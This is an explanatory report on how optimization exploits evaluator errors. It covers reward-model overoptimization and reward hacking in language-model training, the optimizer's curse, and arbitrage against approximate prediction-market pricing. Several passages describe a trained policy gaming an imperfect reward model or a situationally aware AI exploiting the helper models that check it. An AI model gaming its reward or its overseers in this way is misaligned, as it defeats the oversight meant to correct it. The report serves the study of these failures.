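# How optimizers exploit the approximation errors of their evaluators

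## What is an approximate evaluator, and how can an optimizer exploit its errors?

An approximate evaluator uses an easier calculation to estimate a score that is impractical to compute exactly. A chess program rates a position without playing out every continuation, and a company that trains a language model uses a second model to grade the answers because people cannot read them all. Even if the evaluator's errors are small on average, they can do harm when an optimizer searches for high scores, because the search tends to find options that the evaluator overrates.

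Suppose an evaluator scores 100 plans. It is correct on 99 of them, whose true values are all different and range from 1 to 6 points. The last plan is worthless, with a true value of 0, but the evaluator gives it 8. The average error is 0.08 points, which a person who picked plans at random would hardly notice. But a person who picks the plan with the top score always gets the worthless one, where the error is 100 times the average. Checking the ranking would not raise much alarm either, because the evaluator puts 4,851 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 98%, in the right order.

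An evaluator's average error weights every plan equally, but a maximizer selects only one plan, so the average is a poor guide to the error in the plan it selects. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an even smaller example, with only two points, in which training on a score lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the score looked predictive during training.

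An evaluator is any procedure that gives options scores or verdicts that determine what people or machines select or reward. An overseer is a person or system that uses an evaluator to keep an AI's behaviour acceptable. An optimizer is any process that searches for options the evaluator scores highly, with or without intent to deceive. For example, a trader who looks for contracts that a market maker has mispriced is an optimizer, and if the trades profit whatever happens, the trader has found an arbitrage. The true value of an option is the score the evaluator would give if it could carry out its intended computation exactly. Approximation error is the approximate score minus the true value, so the error is +8 for the worthless plan and zero for the rest.

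### Why evaluators approximate

Exact evaluation often requires adding up too many terms. *Variational Inference: A Review for Statisticians* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2018) describes a model in which each of n measurements comes from one of K hidden groups. Computing the probability of the data under this model by direct summation takes one term for each way of assigning measurements to groups, or Kⁿ terms. With 3 groups and 100 measurements, that is about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Approximate inference means estimating such a probability or expectation with less computation. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with the length of a plan. If each step can turn out in ten ways, twenty steps give 10²⁰ histories. Human evaluators are limited mostly by reading time. Someone with five minutes for a long technical answer cannot check every claim in it, even if the instructions ask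 them to.

Sampling replaces the full sum with an average over a limited number of random draws. For example, you can estimate a plan's expected profit by simulating the plan a thousand times and taking the mean. When drawing directly from the right distribution is too hard, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the possibilities, designed to visit each one in proportion to its probability in the long run. Blei and colleagues point out that MCMC requires more computation than the alternatives but yields exact samples in the limit. A real run stops well before the limit, so its samples are only approximate.

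Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions, such as those that treat all the unknown quantities as independent, and searches it for the member closest to the exact answer. This tends to be faster than MCMC but has no comparable guarantee, because more computation will not reach an exact answer that lies outside the family. For neural networks, researchers have used MCMC runs that require a great deal of computation as a reference, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that approximations requiring little computation often differ substantially from that reference.

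Heuristics make no attempt at the intended sum and rely on a shortcut that has worked before. Hand-made scoring rules belong here, as does hurried human judgement, and so do learned models. The learned shortcut that matters most for this subject is the reward model, a neural network that developers train to predict human or other judgements and then use as a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. Annotators see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. In one of their examples the question is who the president of South Africa is; one answer names Jacob Zuma, and the one that the annotator preferred names Cyril Ramaphosa. Developers take a pretrained language model, swap its output layer for one that yields a single number r, and adjust the network until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers.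 The standard formula ties the numbers to choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A 2-point lead therefore means a preference probability of about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the formula's result.

### How an optimizer pushes on a score

Best-of-n is the simplest optimizer. A model generates n candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques to improve an answer with extra computation. Suppose a generator draws each candidate uniformly at random from the 100 plans above. The worthless plan turns up, and therefore wins, about 10% of the time with 10 draws, 63% with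 100, and more than 99% with 500. The number of candidates is one measure of optimization pressure, meaning how hard the search pushes on the score.

Reinforcement learning changes the model, which is now called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. In each round, the policy produces answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more probable. The next round starts from the adjusted policy. After enough rounds, the policy may routinely produce answers that it would almost never have produced at the start.

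How far the policy has moved is usually expressed as a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The measure is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a policy initially gave each of the 100 plans a 1% chance. If it now picks the worthless plan half the time and divides the other half equally among the rest, it has moved by 1.6 in natural-logarithm units. If it always picks the worthless plan, it has moved by 4.6. The measure is not strictly a distance, because swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

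Developers also use KL divergence to restrain the optimizer. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy that only maximizes an imperfect reward model may drift far from its starting point and exploit the model's weaknesses. The usual objective is therefore the expected score minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, so a larger τ means a stronger penalty. Lambert calls this the most popular restraint as of 2026 and derives the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, the best honest plan scores 6 and the worthless one 8. With τ = 10, the optimal policy favours the worthless plan by a factor of only 1.2, but the factor is 7.4 with τ = 1 and nearly 500 million with τ = 0.1. The penalty limits how strongly the policy favours the worthless plan, but no value of τ makes it favour the honest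 one.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which high scores accompany real quality early in training. Later, the policy reaches outputs unlike those the developers used to build the score, and high scores come to reflect superficial marks of quality instead. Overoptimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while the true value falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the model gets better at earning the score on new examples too.

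### Approximation error, wrong goals and missing data

An evaluator can also mislead because it was designed to compute the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* distinguishes between what people actually value (V), the formal target the designers wrote down (T), and the current estimate of that target (U). Approximation error is the gap between U and T, while a misspecified goal is a gap between T and V that better calculation does not close. Yudkowsky imagines designers who define human values as whatever human brains maximally want. While the AI is unsure what brains want, it still treats people's protests as evidence. Once it has worked out T exactly, it concludes that it should feed people heroin, and their protests no longer affect its conclusion. Removing the error between U and T makes the outcome worse in this case, because the AI's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the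 flaw in T.

The gap between U and T itself has more than one cause. Designers may have the right target and plenty of computing power but too few examples. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, split a learned model's error according to what would reduce it. Better optimization reduces error from imperfect training, and more data reduces error from a finite sample. Error from a model class too narrow to contain the truth requires a wider class, and error from applying the model to a new domain usually requires data from that domain. In principle, this suggests testing any evaluator by adding computing time, then adding data, and seeing which changes the score. But Haußmann and colleagues warn that the split is "not strictly separable in practice", since changing the data can also make training more or less stable.

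In learned reward models, approximation error is hard to separate from the effects of a wrong goal and too little data. The network is an imperfectly trained approximation, it has seen a finite set of comparisons, and the annotators' quick preferences are at best a stand-in for what users want. There is also no written-out computation to compare the network against, so one cannot measure how far it falls short. Researchers also use the terms differently. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use "approximation error" for the failure of a reward model built from a finite dataset to represent human preferences. Lambert uses it for a reward model's inability to fit preferences, lists it alongside estimation error and optimization error, and calls it an open research question which of them causes the failures. Definitions of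 the gap also differ in sign. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as score minus true reward, as this report does, while the survey of reward hacking defines it as true reward minus score.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which an automatic checker passes or fails each answer. They prove that the complete training record, with every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter, has the same probability distribution whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. The proof compares cases that share one fixed checker, which never rejects a correct answer, and it works because correctness affects the record only through the checker's verdicts. An alarm based on the record alone is as likely to go off when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong, so the record cannot show whether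 errors exist or where they come from. Detecting them requires outside information, such as audits that establish whether a given accepted answer is correct.

### Which errors matter, and to which search

Random error varies between repeated evaluations and averages out over many of them, while systematic error stays the same. If the worthless plan got its 8 points from an unlucky sample, scoring it again with new draws would probably reveal the error. If it got them because a reward model fails to detect the plan's flaws, repeating the evaluation would give 8 every time.

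An error's direction matters as much as its size. An optimistic error makes an option look better than it is, and a pessimistic error makes it look worse. Suppose the evaluator had instead scored the best plan, worth 6, at −2, and everything else correctly. The average error would be just as large as before, but a maximizer would choose the second-best plan, which is worth about a twentieth of a point less if the values are evenly spread. Pessimistic errors cause large losses when they affect most of the good options, or the only good one.

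*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) takes this further for policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that dominates language-model training. Training generally does not make an output more likely if it scores below the policy's starting average, so an error there is usually harmless unless the output is really one of the best. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, because training may otherwise stay near common, mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. The paper also proves that errors on outputs the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect, although the longer the training, the rarer those outputs must be for the guarantee to hold.

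That last result limits how far the example of the 100 plans applies. An exhaustive search finds the overrated plan at once, but gradual training might take a long time to find it if the initial policy gives that plan a one-in-a-billion chance. The theory covers simplified policies with a single prompt and exact gradients. In experiments with real language models, accuracy measures that weight errors by their harm typically predicted the outcome of training better than plain ranking accuracy did, but their correlation with the outcome was sometimes still weak.

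The optimizers so far have searched blindly, without a model of the evaluator. Best-of-n picks overrated options only because they have high scores, which is why Yudkowsky stresses that no ill will is needed. People disagree about how much blind search is dangerous. In the comments on Turner and Baker's essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner argues that a sensible planner considers perhaps three plans at a time and avoids thoughts likely to fool it. A commenter replies that people plan this way and still fall for scams and cults. Three random plans out of the 100 would include the worthless one 3% of the time, which is tolerable for a single errand but much less so for a system that makes thousands of choices a day.

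A search that models the evaluator can work out where the evaluator's errors lie and aim at them, however rare they are. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) considers when a main AI system will exploit a helper model that developers use to train or check it. The risk is higher if the helper supplies the training signal, or if the main system has situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances. The risk also depends on how much computing power is available for developing an exploit. A helper is less exposed if its output has little to do with what the main system is optimizing, as with a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings.

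## How do traders profit from a market maker with approximate prices?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 when Duke wins a basketball tournament and costs 15 cents, traders read the price as a 15% chance that Duke wins. On an exchange, every buyer needs a seller. An automated market maker is an algorithm that quotes a price for every contract and takes the other side of every trade, so people can trade even contracts that nobody else wants to trade.

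A market maker with approximate prices is an evaluator, because its prices determine which trades are worth making. The cost of its errors is unusually easy to study, because the trader's gain and the market maker's loss are both in dollars.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The best-known pricing rule is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the early 2000s. Each possible outcome ω has a contract that pays $1 if ω happens, and q_ω is the number of shares of it that traders hold. The market maker calculates a cost function C from these numbers, and a trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price p of each contract is the gradient of C, meaning the rate at which C rises as traders buy more of that contract:

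$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_{\omega} e^{q_\omega/b}, \qquad p_\omega = \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_\omega} = \frac{e^{q_\omega/b}}{\sum_{\omega'} e^{q_{\omega'}/b}}$$

The prices always add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The liquidity parameter b sets how much buying it takes to move them. With two outcomes and b = 100, both contracts start at 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 shares of the first contract pays $28.09, or about 56 cents each, and raises its price to 62 cents. If the first outcome then happens, the market maker pays out $50 and loses $21.91.

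When n outcomes start at equal prices, the market maker can lose at most b ln n, or $69.31 in this example, however much people buy. As buying continues, the price approaches $1, and a share sold for nearly $1 can add almost nothing to the loss. The loss works as a subsidy for information. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues point out in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that a trader who considers only the current trade does best, on average, by moving the price to his or her honest estimate.

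### Why exact prices are out of reach

Many people want to bet on combinations of events, such as a Democratic win in both Ohio and Florida. A single LMSR market over all combinations would keep the prices consistent, and its subsidy would be affordable. M yes-or-no events have 2^M joint outcomes, so the market maker can lose at most b ln 2^M, which is only M times the limit for one two-outcome market. For the 63 games of the US college basketball tournament, the limit is about $4,367 at b = 100. But the sum in C is hard to calculate, because it has 2⁶³ terms, or about 9 × 10¹⁸.

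Chen and colleagues prove that there is no general shortcut unless every problem in the class #P can be solved efficiently. In these problems, the task is to count the solutions to a puzzle, such as the ways to colour a network with three colours. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for every problem in #P and in the better-known class NP.

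One proof concerns a race with n horses and contracts of the form "horse i finishes in position j". The cost function, C, is b times the logarithm of a sum over all n! finishing orders. That sum is the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers. To calculate a permanent, you pick one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible way of picking. Chen and colleagues show how to choose the share numbers so that calculating C would also give the permanent of any table of zeros and ones, which was already known to be #P-hard to calculate. Calculating a single price, or the charge for a single trade, is just as hard. These calculations are also #P-hard for bets that one horse will beat another and for bets on pairs of yes-or-no events. Yet matching buyers with sellers for the finishing-position bets, with no market maker, takes only polynomial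 time.

The simplest way around the problem is to run a separate market for each contract, or for each small group of contracts, and ignore the logical connections between them. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012), in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, describe this as standard practice. On the Irish market Intrade, the price of "Romney to sweep the first five primaries" could rise above that of "Romney to win Iowa", although Iowa was one of the five. With LMSR, the loss limits of separate markets also add up. Ten yes-or-no events form 1,023 combinations, counting single events. A market for each would raise the total loss limit to at least 1,023 times that of a single two-outcome market, compared with ten times for one joint market.

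The other way is to keep the joint market and estimate its prices from random samples, a method called Monte Carlo. In *An Efficient Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Pricing Combinatorial Prediction Markets for Tournaments*, Xia and Pennock use importance sampling, which draws outcomes from a convenient distribution and weights each draw to correct for its difference from the true distribution. For a large family of contracts, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, their algorithm's estimate is very likely to be within any chosen percentage of the exact price, and its running time grows only polynomially as that percentage shrinks.

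Yahoo used a simpler version of importance sampling in Predictalot, a play-money market that attracted thousands of basketball fans in 2010. Dudík and colleagues report that the volatile prices annoyed users and made it harder to control the market maker's losses and to accept limit orders (orders to trade only up to a given price). *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) adds that the volatility grew as the tournament went on, because the probabilities implied by the market's prices moved further from the distribution that supplied the samples.

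Predictalot also drew independent sets of samples for the price it quoted and the price it charged. Otherwise, a trader could profit from the sampling noise alone. Suppose the exact price is 30 cents and each new quote is typically off by 1.5 cents. A trader who asks for 20 quotes and buys at the lowest pays about 27 cents on average. If the market maker draws new samples after the trader commits, the average price is 30 cents again. This is an example of fresh randomness, meaning random choices that an evaluator makes only after the option it judges is fixed. The drawback was that some Predictalot trades went through at prices quite different from those users had seen.

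### The largest guaranteed profit

A list of prices is coherent if some probability distribution over the outcomes could have produced it. If the prices are incoherent, there is an arbitrage, and a standard theorem gives its size. Kroer and colleagues state it for any market maker with a convex cost function. The largest profit that a trader can guarantee equals the Bregman divergence between the current prices p and the nearest coherent prices μ. For LMSR, the Bregman divergence is b times the KL divergence, the same measure that researchers use for how far a policy has moved in training:

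$$\text{largest guaranteed profit} = \min_{\mu\ \text{coherent}} D(\mu\,\|\,p), \qquad D(\mu\,\|\,p) = b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,p)\ \text{for LMSR}$$

With several separate LMSR markets, you add up the divergences.

D(μ‖p) is also the highest expected profit available to a trader who believes μ when the prices are p. If a trade guarantees some profit whatever happens, its expected profit is at least that large under every coherent belief. The guaranteed profit therefore cannot exceed the smallest value of D(μ‖p) over all coherent beliefs μ, which is the minimum in the formula. The proof then shows that moving the prices to the nearest coherent list reaches this limit.

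Suppose that A costs 0.40 and "A and B" costs 0.50 in two separate LMSR markets, each with liquidity parameter b. These prices are incoherent because "A and B" cannot be more likely than A. The nearest coherent prices are equal, at about 0.4495 each. The KL divergence of the coherent price from the original is 0.00504 in the first market and 0.00511 in the second, so a trader can guarantee a profit of about 0.0102b, or $1.02 at b = 100.

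To collect it, the trader buys 20.27 shares of A for about $8.61, which raises the price of A to 0.4495, and sells 20.27 shares of "A and B" for about $9.62, which lowers that price to 0.4495. The difference, calculated before rounding, is $1.02. What happens next depends on the events:

| Outcome | Profit on the trades | Received for A | Owed on "A and B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does not happen | $1.02 | $0 | $0 | $1.02 |
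| A and B both happen | $1.02 | $20.27 | $20.27 | $1.02 |
| A happens without B | $1.02 | $20.27 | $0 | $21.29 |

The first pair of shares earns nearly 10 cents, and each later pair earns less because the two prices are converging. Beyond 0.4495, another pair would cost more than it brings in. For the same reason, the profit shrinks faster than the error. If "A and B" had started at 0.45, half as far above A, the guaranteed profit would have been about 26 cents, a quarter as much.

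The theorem covers only guaranteed profits, and coherent prices can still be badly wrong. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) considers a market maker that prices "A and B" by multiplying the price of A by the price of B. These prices are coherent because they would be correct if the events were independent. But if A and B each have a 50% chance and nearly always happen together, the market maker charges 25 cents for a bet worth almost 50. A trader who knows about the correlation can buy this bet repeatedly at a large expected profit, even though no profit is guaranteed.

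### Market makers that trade against themselves

A market maker can find and carry out an arbitrage before anyone else does. In the example, it would make the same two trades on its own account, keep the $1.02, and leave both prices at 0.4495. Dudík and colleagues built a market maker on this principle. It prices contracts in separate LMSR markets, which is fast, and after each trade it checks the prices against linear constraints. A simple constraint is that "A and B" may not cost more than A. Others use the prices of single events and pairs to limit the price of "A or B or C". Whenever the prices violate a constraint, some bundle of contracts costs less than it is certain to pay, and the market maker buys it. Dudík and colleagues prove that these trades lower the limit on the market maker's total loss by exactly the profit they lock in.

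There are exponentially many constraints, so the algorithm looks only for badly violated ones, and the constraints it can check don't include all those that matter. Suppose A, B and C each cost $0.50, and the contracts on two of them happening together cost practically nothing. These prices are possible for any two of the events but not for all three, because the probabilities of events that never happen together cannot add up to 150%. A trader who sells one share of each event and buys the three nearly free pair contracts receives about $1.50 and owes at most $1. If the market also lists "A or B or C", a stronger constraint catches this case, but other incoherent prices still pass because the algorithm checks prices against a set that is larger and simpler than the set of coherent prices. Dudík and colleagues drew on research in variational inference, which uses similar simplified sets to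 approximate probabilities.

They tested the market maker on more than 300,000 probability estimates that 16,000 people had given before the 2008 US presidential election, covering results in single states and combinations of up to three. For each estimate, a simulated trader bought a contract until its price matched the estimate or the trader's budget ran out. For ten states, where exact LMSR was still feasible, the new market maker forecast the results better than separate markets did at all but the smallest budgets, and roughly as well as exact LMSR. It also beat separate markets when the test covered all 50 states, although for pairs of states the simplest constraints alone did better than the full set. With large budgets, it made money by collecting the arbitrage that reckless purchases had created. But none of the simulated traders looked for arbitrage, so the experiment is better evidence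 about accuracy than about resistance to exploitation.

Kroer and colleagues tried to remove all the arbitrage. They describe the possible results of a tournament by constraints on whole numbers. For example, Duke and Cornell cannot both win five games, because they would meet in the fifth round. The algorithm keeps a short list of possible results and finds the mixture of them whose prices are closest to the current ones. An integer-programming solver, software that looks for the best whole-number solution, then finds a result that would improve the mixture. The algorithm adds that result to the list and repeats until its trade guarantees a chosen share of the available profit. If a new customer interrupts it early, it makes a smaller safe trade or none, so the loss limit still holds.

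The test replayed bets from Predictalot in a market with 2⁶³ outcomes. The paper gives the size of the data as 88,000 trades on 5,000 contracts in its introduction, but as 63,689 bets in its data section. The algorithm had 30 minutes for each attempt to remove all arbitrage, and it first succeeded only after 45 of the 63 games were over. From then on, its forecasts scored a median of 38% better than those of the linear-constraint method on the variables in the market, such as how many games a team would win, and 9% better on the bundles that people had bought. Over the whole period, the median gains were only 3.3% and 2.2%. Removing all arbitrage therefore became practical only once most of the uncertainty had gone, so the market maker had to rely on approximations for most of the tournament.

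More recent designs try to prevent inconsistent prices by letting related contracts share information. The commercial motive is the popularity of parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) reports that parlays grew from under 3% of trading volume on the US exchange Kalshi to about 22% within roughly six months of their introduction in late September 2025. Its market maker keeps a separate LMSR market for each combination of events, but the share number used to price "A and B" includes the numbers from the markets for A and for B. When someone buys A, every parlay that requires A also becomes more expensive.

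Moshrefi and colleagues replayed the trades from 83 professional basketball games on Kalshi. Separate parlay markets lost $174,050 in total, while the linked design earned $31 with the same b and did better in 64 of the games. The replay cannot show how traders would have reacted to the new prices. The computation needed to price a parlay of m events is proportional to 4^m, however many events the exchange lists. 4^m is about 16,000 for seven events and about a trillion for twenty. The guarantees on losses assume informed traders who report their beliefs honestly, so they do not cover someone who searches for flaws in the linking rule.

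*ParlayMarket* describes a market maker that takes all its prices from a single probability model, with one parameter for each event and one for each pair of events. If the market maker calculates these prices exactly, they are coherent and no trader can guarantee a profit. They can still be wrong where three or more events are connected in ways that pairs do not capture. The model also has to learn the connections from parlay trades. In simulations where people traded parlays, it lost less money than every rival that had to learn the connections or ignored them, but it lost more than all the alternatives when people traded only single events. For large groups of events, Rana and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a fast approximation called loopy belief propagation, and the prices are then no longer certain to be coherent.

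### Arbitrage on real exchanges

The largest estimate of arbitrage profits is for Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders extracted $39.6 million from markets that closed between 1 April 2024 and 1 April 2025. The most successful account made about $2 million in about 4,000 transactions. Polymarket was an order-book exchange throughout this period, so traders posted offers and the exchange matched them. The profits therefore came from offers with inconsistent prices, and are not direct evidence of what traders can earn from a market maker that approximates its prices.

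Saguillo and colleagues grouped each trader's purchases and sales into windows of about one hour and looked for sets of contracts that cost less than their guaranteed payout. Traders made about $10.6 million from the "yes" and "no" contracts on a single question, whose prices should add up to $1, and another $29 million from markets with several possible answers. They made only about $95,000 from separate markets with a logical connection, as in the worked example. The researchers checked only pairs of markets and found just 13 suitable pairs, all about the 2024 US election.

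The $39.6 million is probably too high as a measure of risk-free profit. The trades were not simultaneous, so a person who bought "yes" and then "no" half an hour later, after the news had changed, could count as an arbitrageur. Saguillo and colleagues also included traders who left out unlikely answers and would have lost money if one had come true. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied a stricter test to markets with several answers. For most strategies, they required a trader to acquire the whole set of contracts within about ten seconds before converting it. They found $1.12 million in arbitrage profit, using data through the end of 2025. The two studies cover different periods and strategies, but the gap between $29 million and $1.12 million suggests that the total depends heavily on what one counts as arbitrage.

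Gebele and colleagues also found that inconsistent prices were more common where it took longer to profit from them. Polymarket lets traders immediately convert certain sets of "no" contracts into cash and "yes" contracts. It offers no conversion in the other direction, so a trader who spots an error there usually has to buy a complete set and wait for the event. Strategies that used the conversion made $1.086 million, nearly all the profit, and most of the remaining errors were in the other direction.

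The logical mistake in the worked example also occurs in basketball betting, where a team that wins by more than a given margin must also win. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, compared the prices of contracts on these two outcomes over 173 games and found 290 occasions when the prices allowed a guaranteed profit. The opportunities during play lasted a median of 16 seconds. The median return was about 1%, and in 77% of cases so few shares were on offer at those prices that a trader could buy only about 15 on average. The researchers recorded prices every few seconds, so they missed any shorter opportunities.

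Traders cannot always exploit an impossible price. Rana and colleagues asked for quotes on 33 two-event parlays on Kalshi, where outside firms set the prices, and 13 of the quotes were higher than the price of one of the two events alone. The quotes were the firms' selling prices and included a markup. A trader gains nothing by buying at an inflated price, and gains by selling only if somebody else will buy at that price.

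### Are AI overseers like market makers?

The comparison with AI oversight works best for the search. A trader looks through a huge number of contracts for the few with wrong prices, much as a policy in training comes across answers that a reward model overrates. The trader in the worked example needed to know nothing about A or B, only that the two prices contradicted each other. Kroer and colleagues want to remove arbitrage partly to reward traders for "information rather than computation". Similarly, an AI system could exploit inconsistencies in an overseer's judgements without understanding the subject any better than the overseer. Logical induction, a theory of reasoning with limited computing power, goes further and judges a reasoner by whether traders could exploit its beliefs indefinitely.

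However, purchases in an LMSR market move the price against the buyer, which is why the profit in the example stopped at $1.02. If both prices had stayed fixed, the trader could have made 10 cents on every pair of shares, or $100 on a thousand pairs. A reward model's scores usually stay fixed while a policy trains on them, so an overrated answer gets the same score the thousandth time as the first. In this respect, the reward model is closer to the market maker that multiplies prices together, whose error on "A and B" remains however many people buy the contract. An overseer can lower the scores of known exploits by retraining the reward model on them, but the scores change only when the model is retrained.

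Market contracts also settle, paying according to the facts once the result is known, so a trader who has bought overpriced contracts will lose money on average. Traders therefore have a reason to look for errors in both directions, and they tend to correct prices by selling what is too expensive and buying what is too cheap. An AI system that earns reward from a score benefits only from optimistic errors, and it usually keeps the reward if the answer turns out to be wrong. An overseer can imitate settlement by auditing some answers and taking back the reward for bad ones, but for many tasks nobody ever establishes the right answer.

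The operator of an LMSR market limits in advance how much traders can take by choosing b and the list of outcomes, but an overseer who approves a harmful action because of an approximation error has no such limit on the damage.

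## Why does picking the highest score favour overestimated options?

Even if an evaluator's errors average zero for every option, its score for the winning option tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces that paper's simplest example, in which three options are each worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who always picks it gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected. This shortfall grows to 1.54 with ten options and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 with thirty.

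If A is the option with the highest score and B is the option with the highest true value, then A's score is at least as high as B's and A's true value is at most B's. A's error (score minus true value) is therefore at least as large as B's. B is the same option however the scores turn out, so its error averages zero, and A's error must average zero or more.

The curse is weaker if the options are easy to tell apart. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The 2006 paper printed 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) The curse is also weaker if the options share their errors. Suppose two equally good options each get a score that is 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score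 is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overrated by half a point on average. The average overestimate falls to zero if both errors always go the same way, whereas the winner is overrated by a full point every time if they always go opposite ways.

### Normally distributed errors

Now suppose that the options differ in quality, and that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since each score is the sum of a true value and an error with the same distribution, each accounts for half of the best score on average. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, compared with 3.2 for the option that a perfect evaluator would pick.

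| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen option grow with every row. A random pick would be worth 0 on average, while the pick made with the noisy evaluator is worth 71% of what a perfect evaluator's pick would be, however many candidates there are. If the errors were three times as large, the best of 1,000 candidates would score about 10.2 and be worth about 1.0. The score would be a very poor forecast of the option's value, but the option would still be better than a random pick on average.

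Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the calculation to normal errors that depend on the true value. If a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then among options that score above a high threshold m,

$$\text{average true value} \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the example. They assume that true values vary more than errors do, which makes the fraction always positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the evaluator tends to overrate bad options. Each extra point of score then goes with a quarter of a point less true value, so picking the top score is worse than picking at random.

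The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse concerns the forecast, and that the choice itself may be sensible. He adds that anyone who uses such forecasts to value a tree of choices and chance events will overestimate it. This overestimate can lead to the wrong choice earlier in the tree. Suppose an executive can take a safe project worth 0.5 or start a research programme that will let her choose among three designs, all truly worth 0. If she values the programme at the highest of three estimates with errors of standard deviation 1, the programme looks better than the safe project two times in three. Any planner that alternates between choosing the best option and averaging over chance events can make this mistake at every choice.

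### Optimizing a sampled average

Sample average approximation (SAA) draws N random scenarios once, keeps them fixed, and looks for the plan with the best average over them. The winning plan comes out on top partly because it is good and partly because it suits the particular scenarios drawn.

Suppose the task is to choose a number that minimizes the expected squared error in predicting a random quantity with a variance of 1. The best choice is the true mean, which has an expected squared error of 1. A person who has only ten draws will choose their average. The squared error of that choice averages 0.9 on the same ten draws and 1.1 on new draws. On average, then, the ten draws underestimate the error of the choice, and even put it below the lowest expected error that any choice could achieve. With N draws, the two figures are 1 − 1/N and 1 + 1/N.

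Mak and colleagues proved in 1999 that this bias is general and shrinks as the sample grows. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) states that, for maximization, the expected value of the sampled optimum is never below the true optimum and never rises when the number of scenarios, N, increases by one. The first part holds because the best sampled average is at least as high as the sampled average of the truly best plan, which is correct on average. The second part holds because a plan's average over N + 1 scenarios equals the mean of the N + 1 averages you get by leaving out one scenario at a time. No single plan can score higher than the mean you would get by choosing the best plan separately for each of those averages.

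The effect of this bias varies in practice. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) finds that in many cases the bias falls slowly and can still be significant with large samples. But Balandat, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *BOTORCH*, deliberately fixed the samples in software that chooses the next experiment, because a score that does not fluctuate is much easier to optimize. They report that the bias had only a minor effect on performance compared with the exact score. They also prove that, if scores are smooth and the range of options is limited, the chosen experiment approaches the best one as samples are added.

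### Correcting the winner's score

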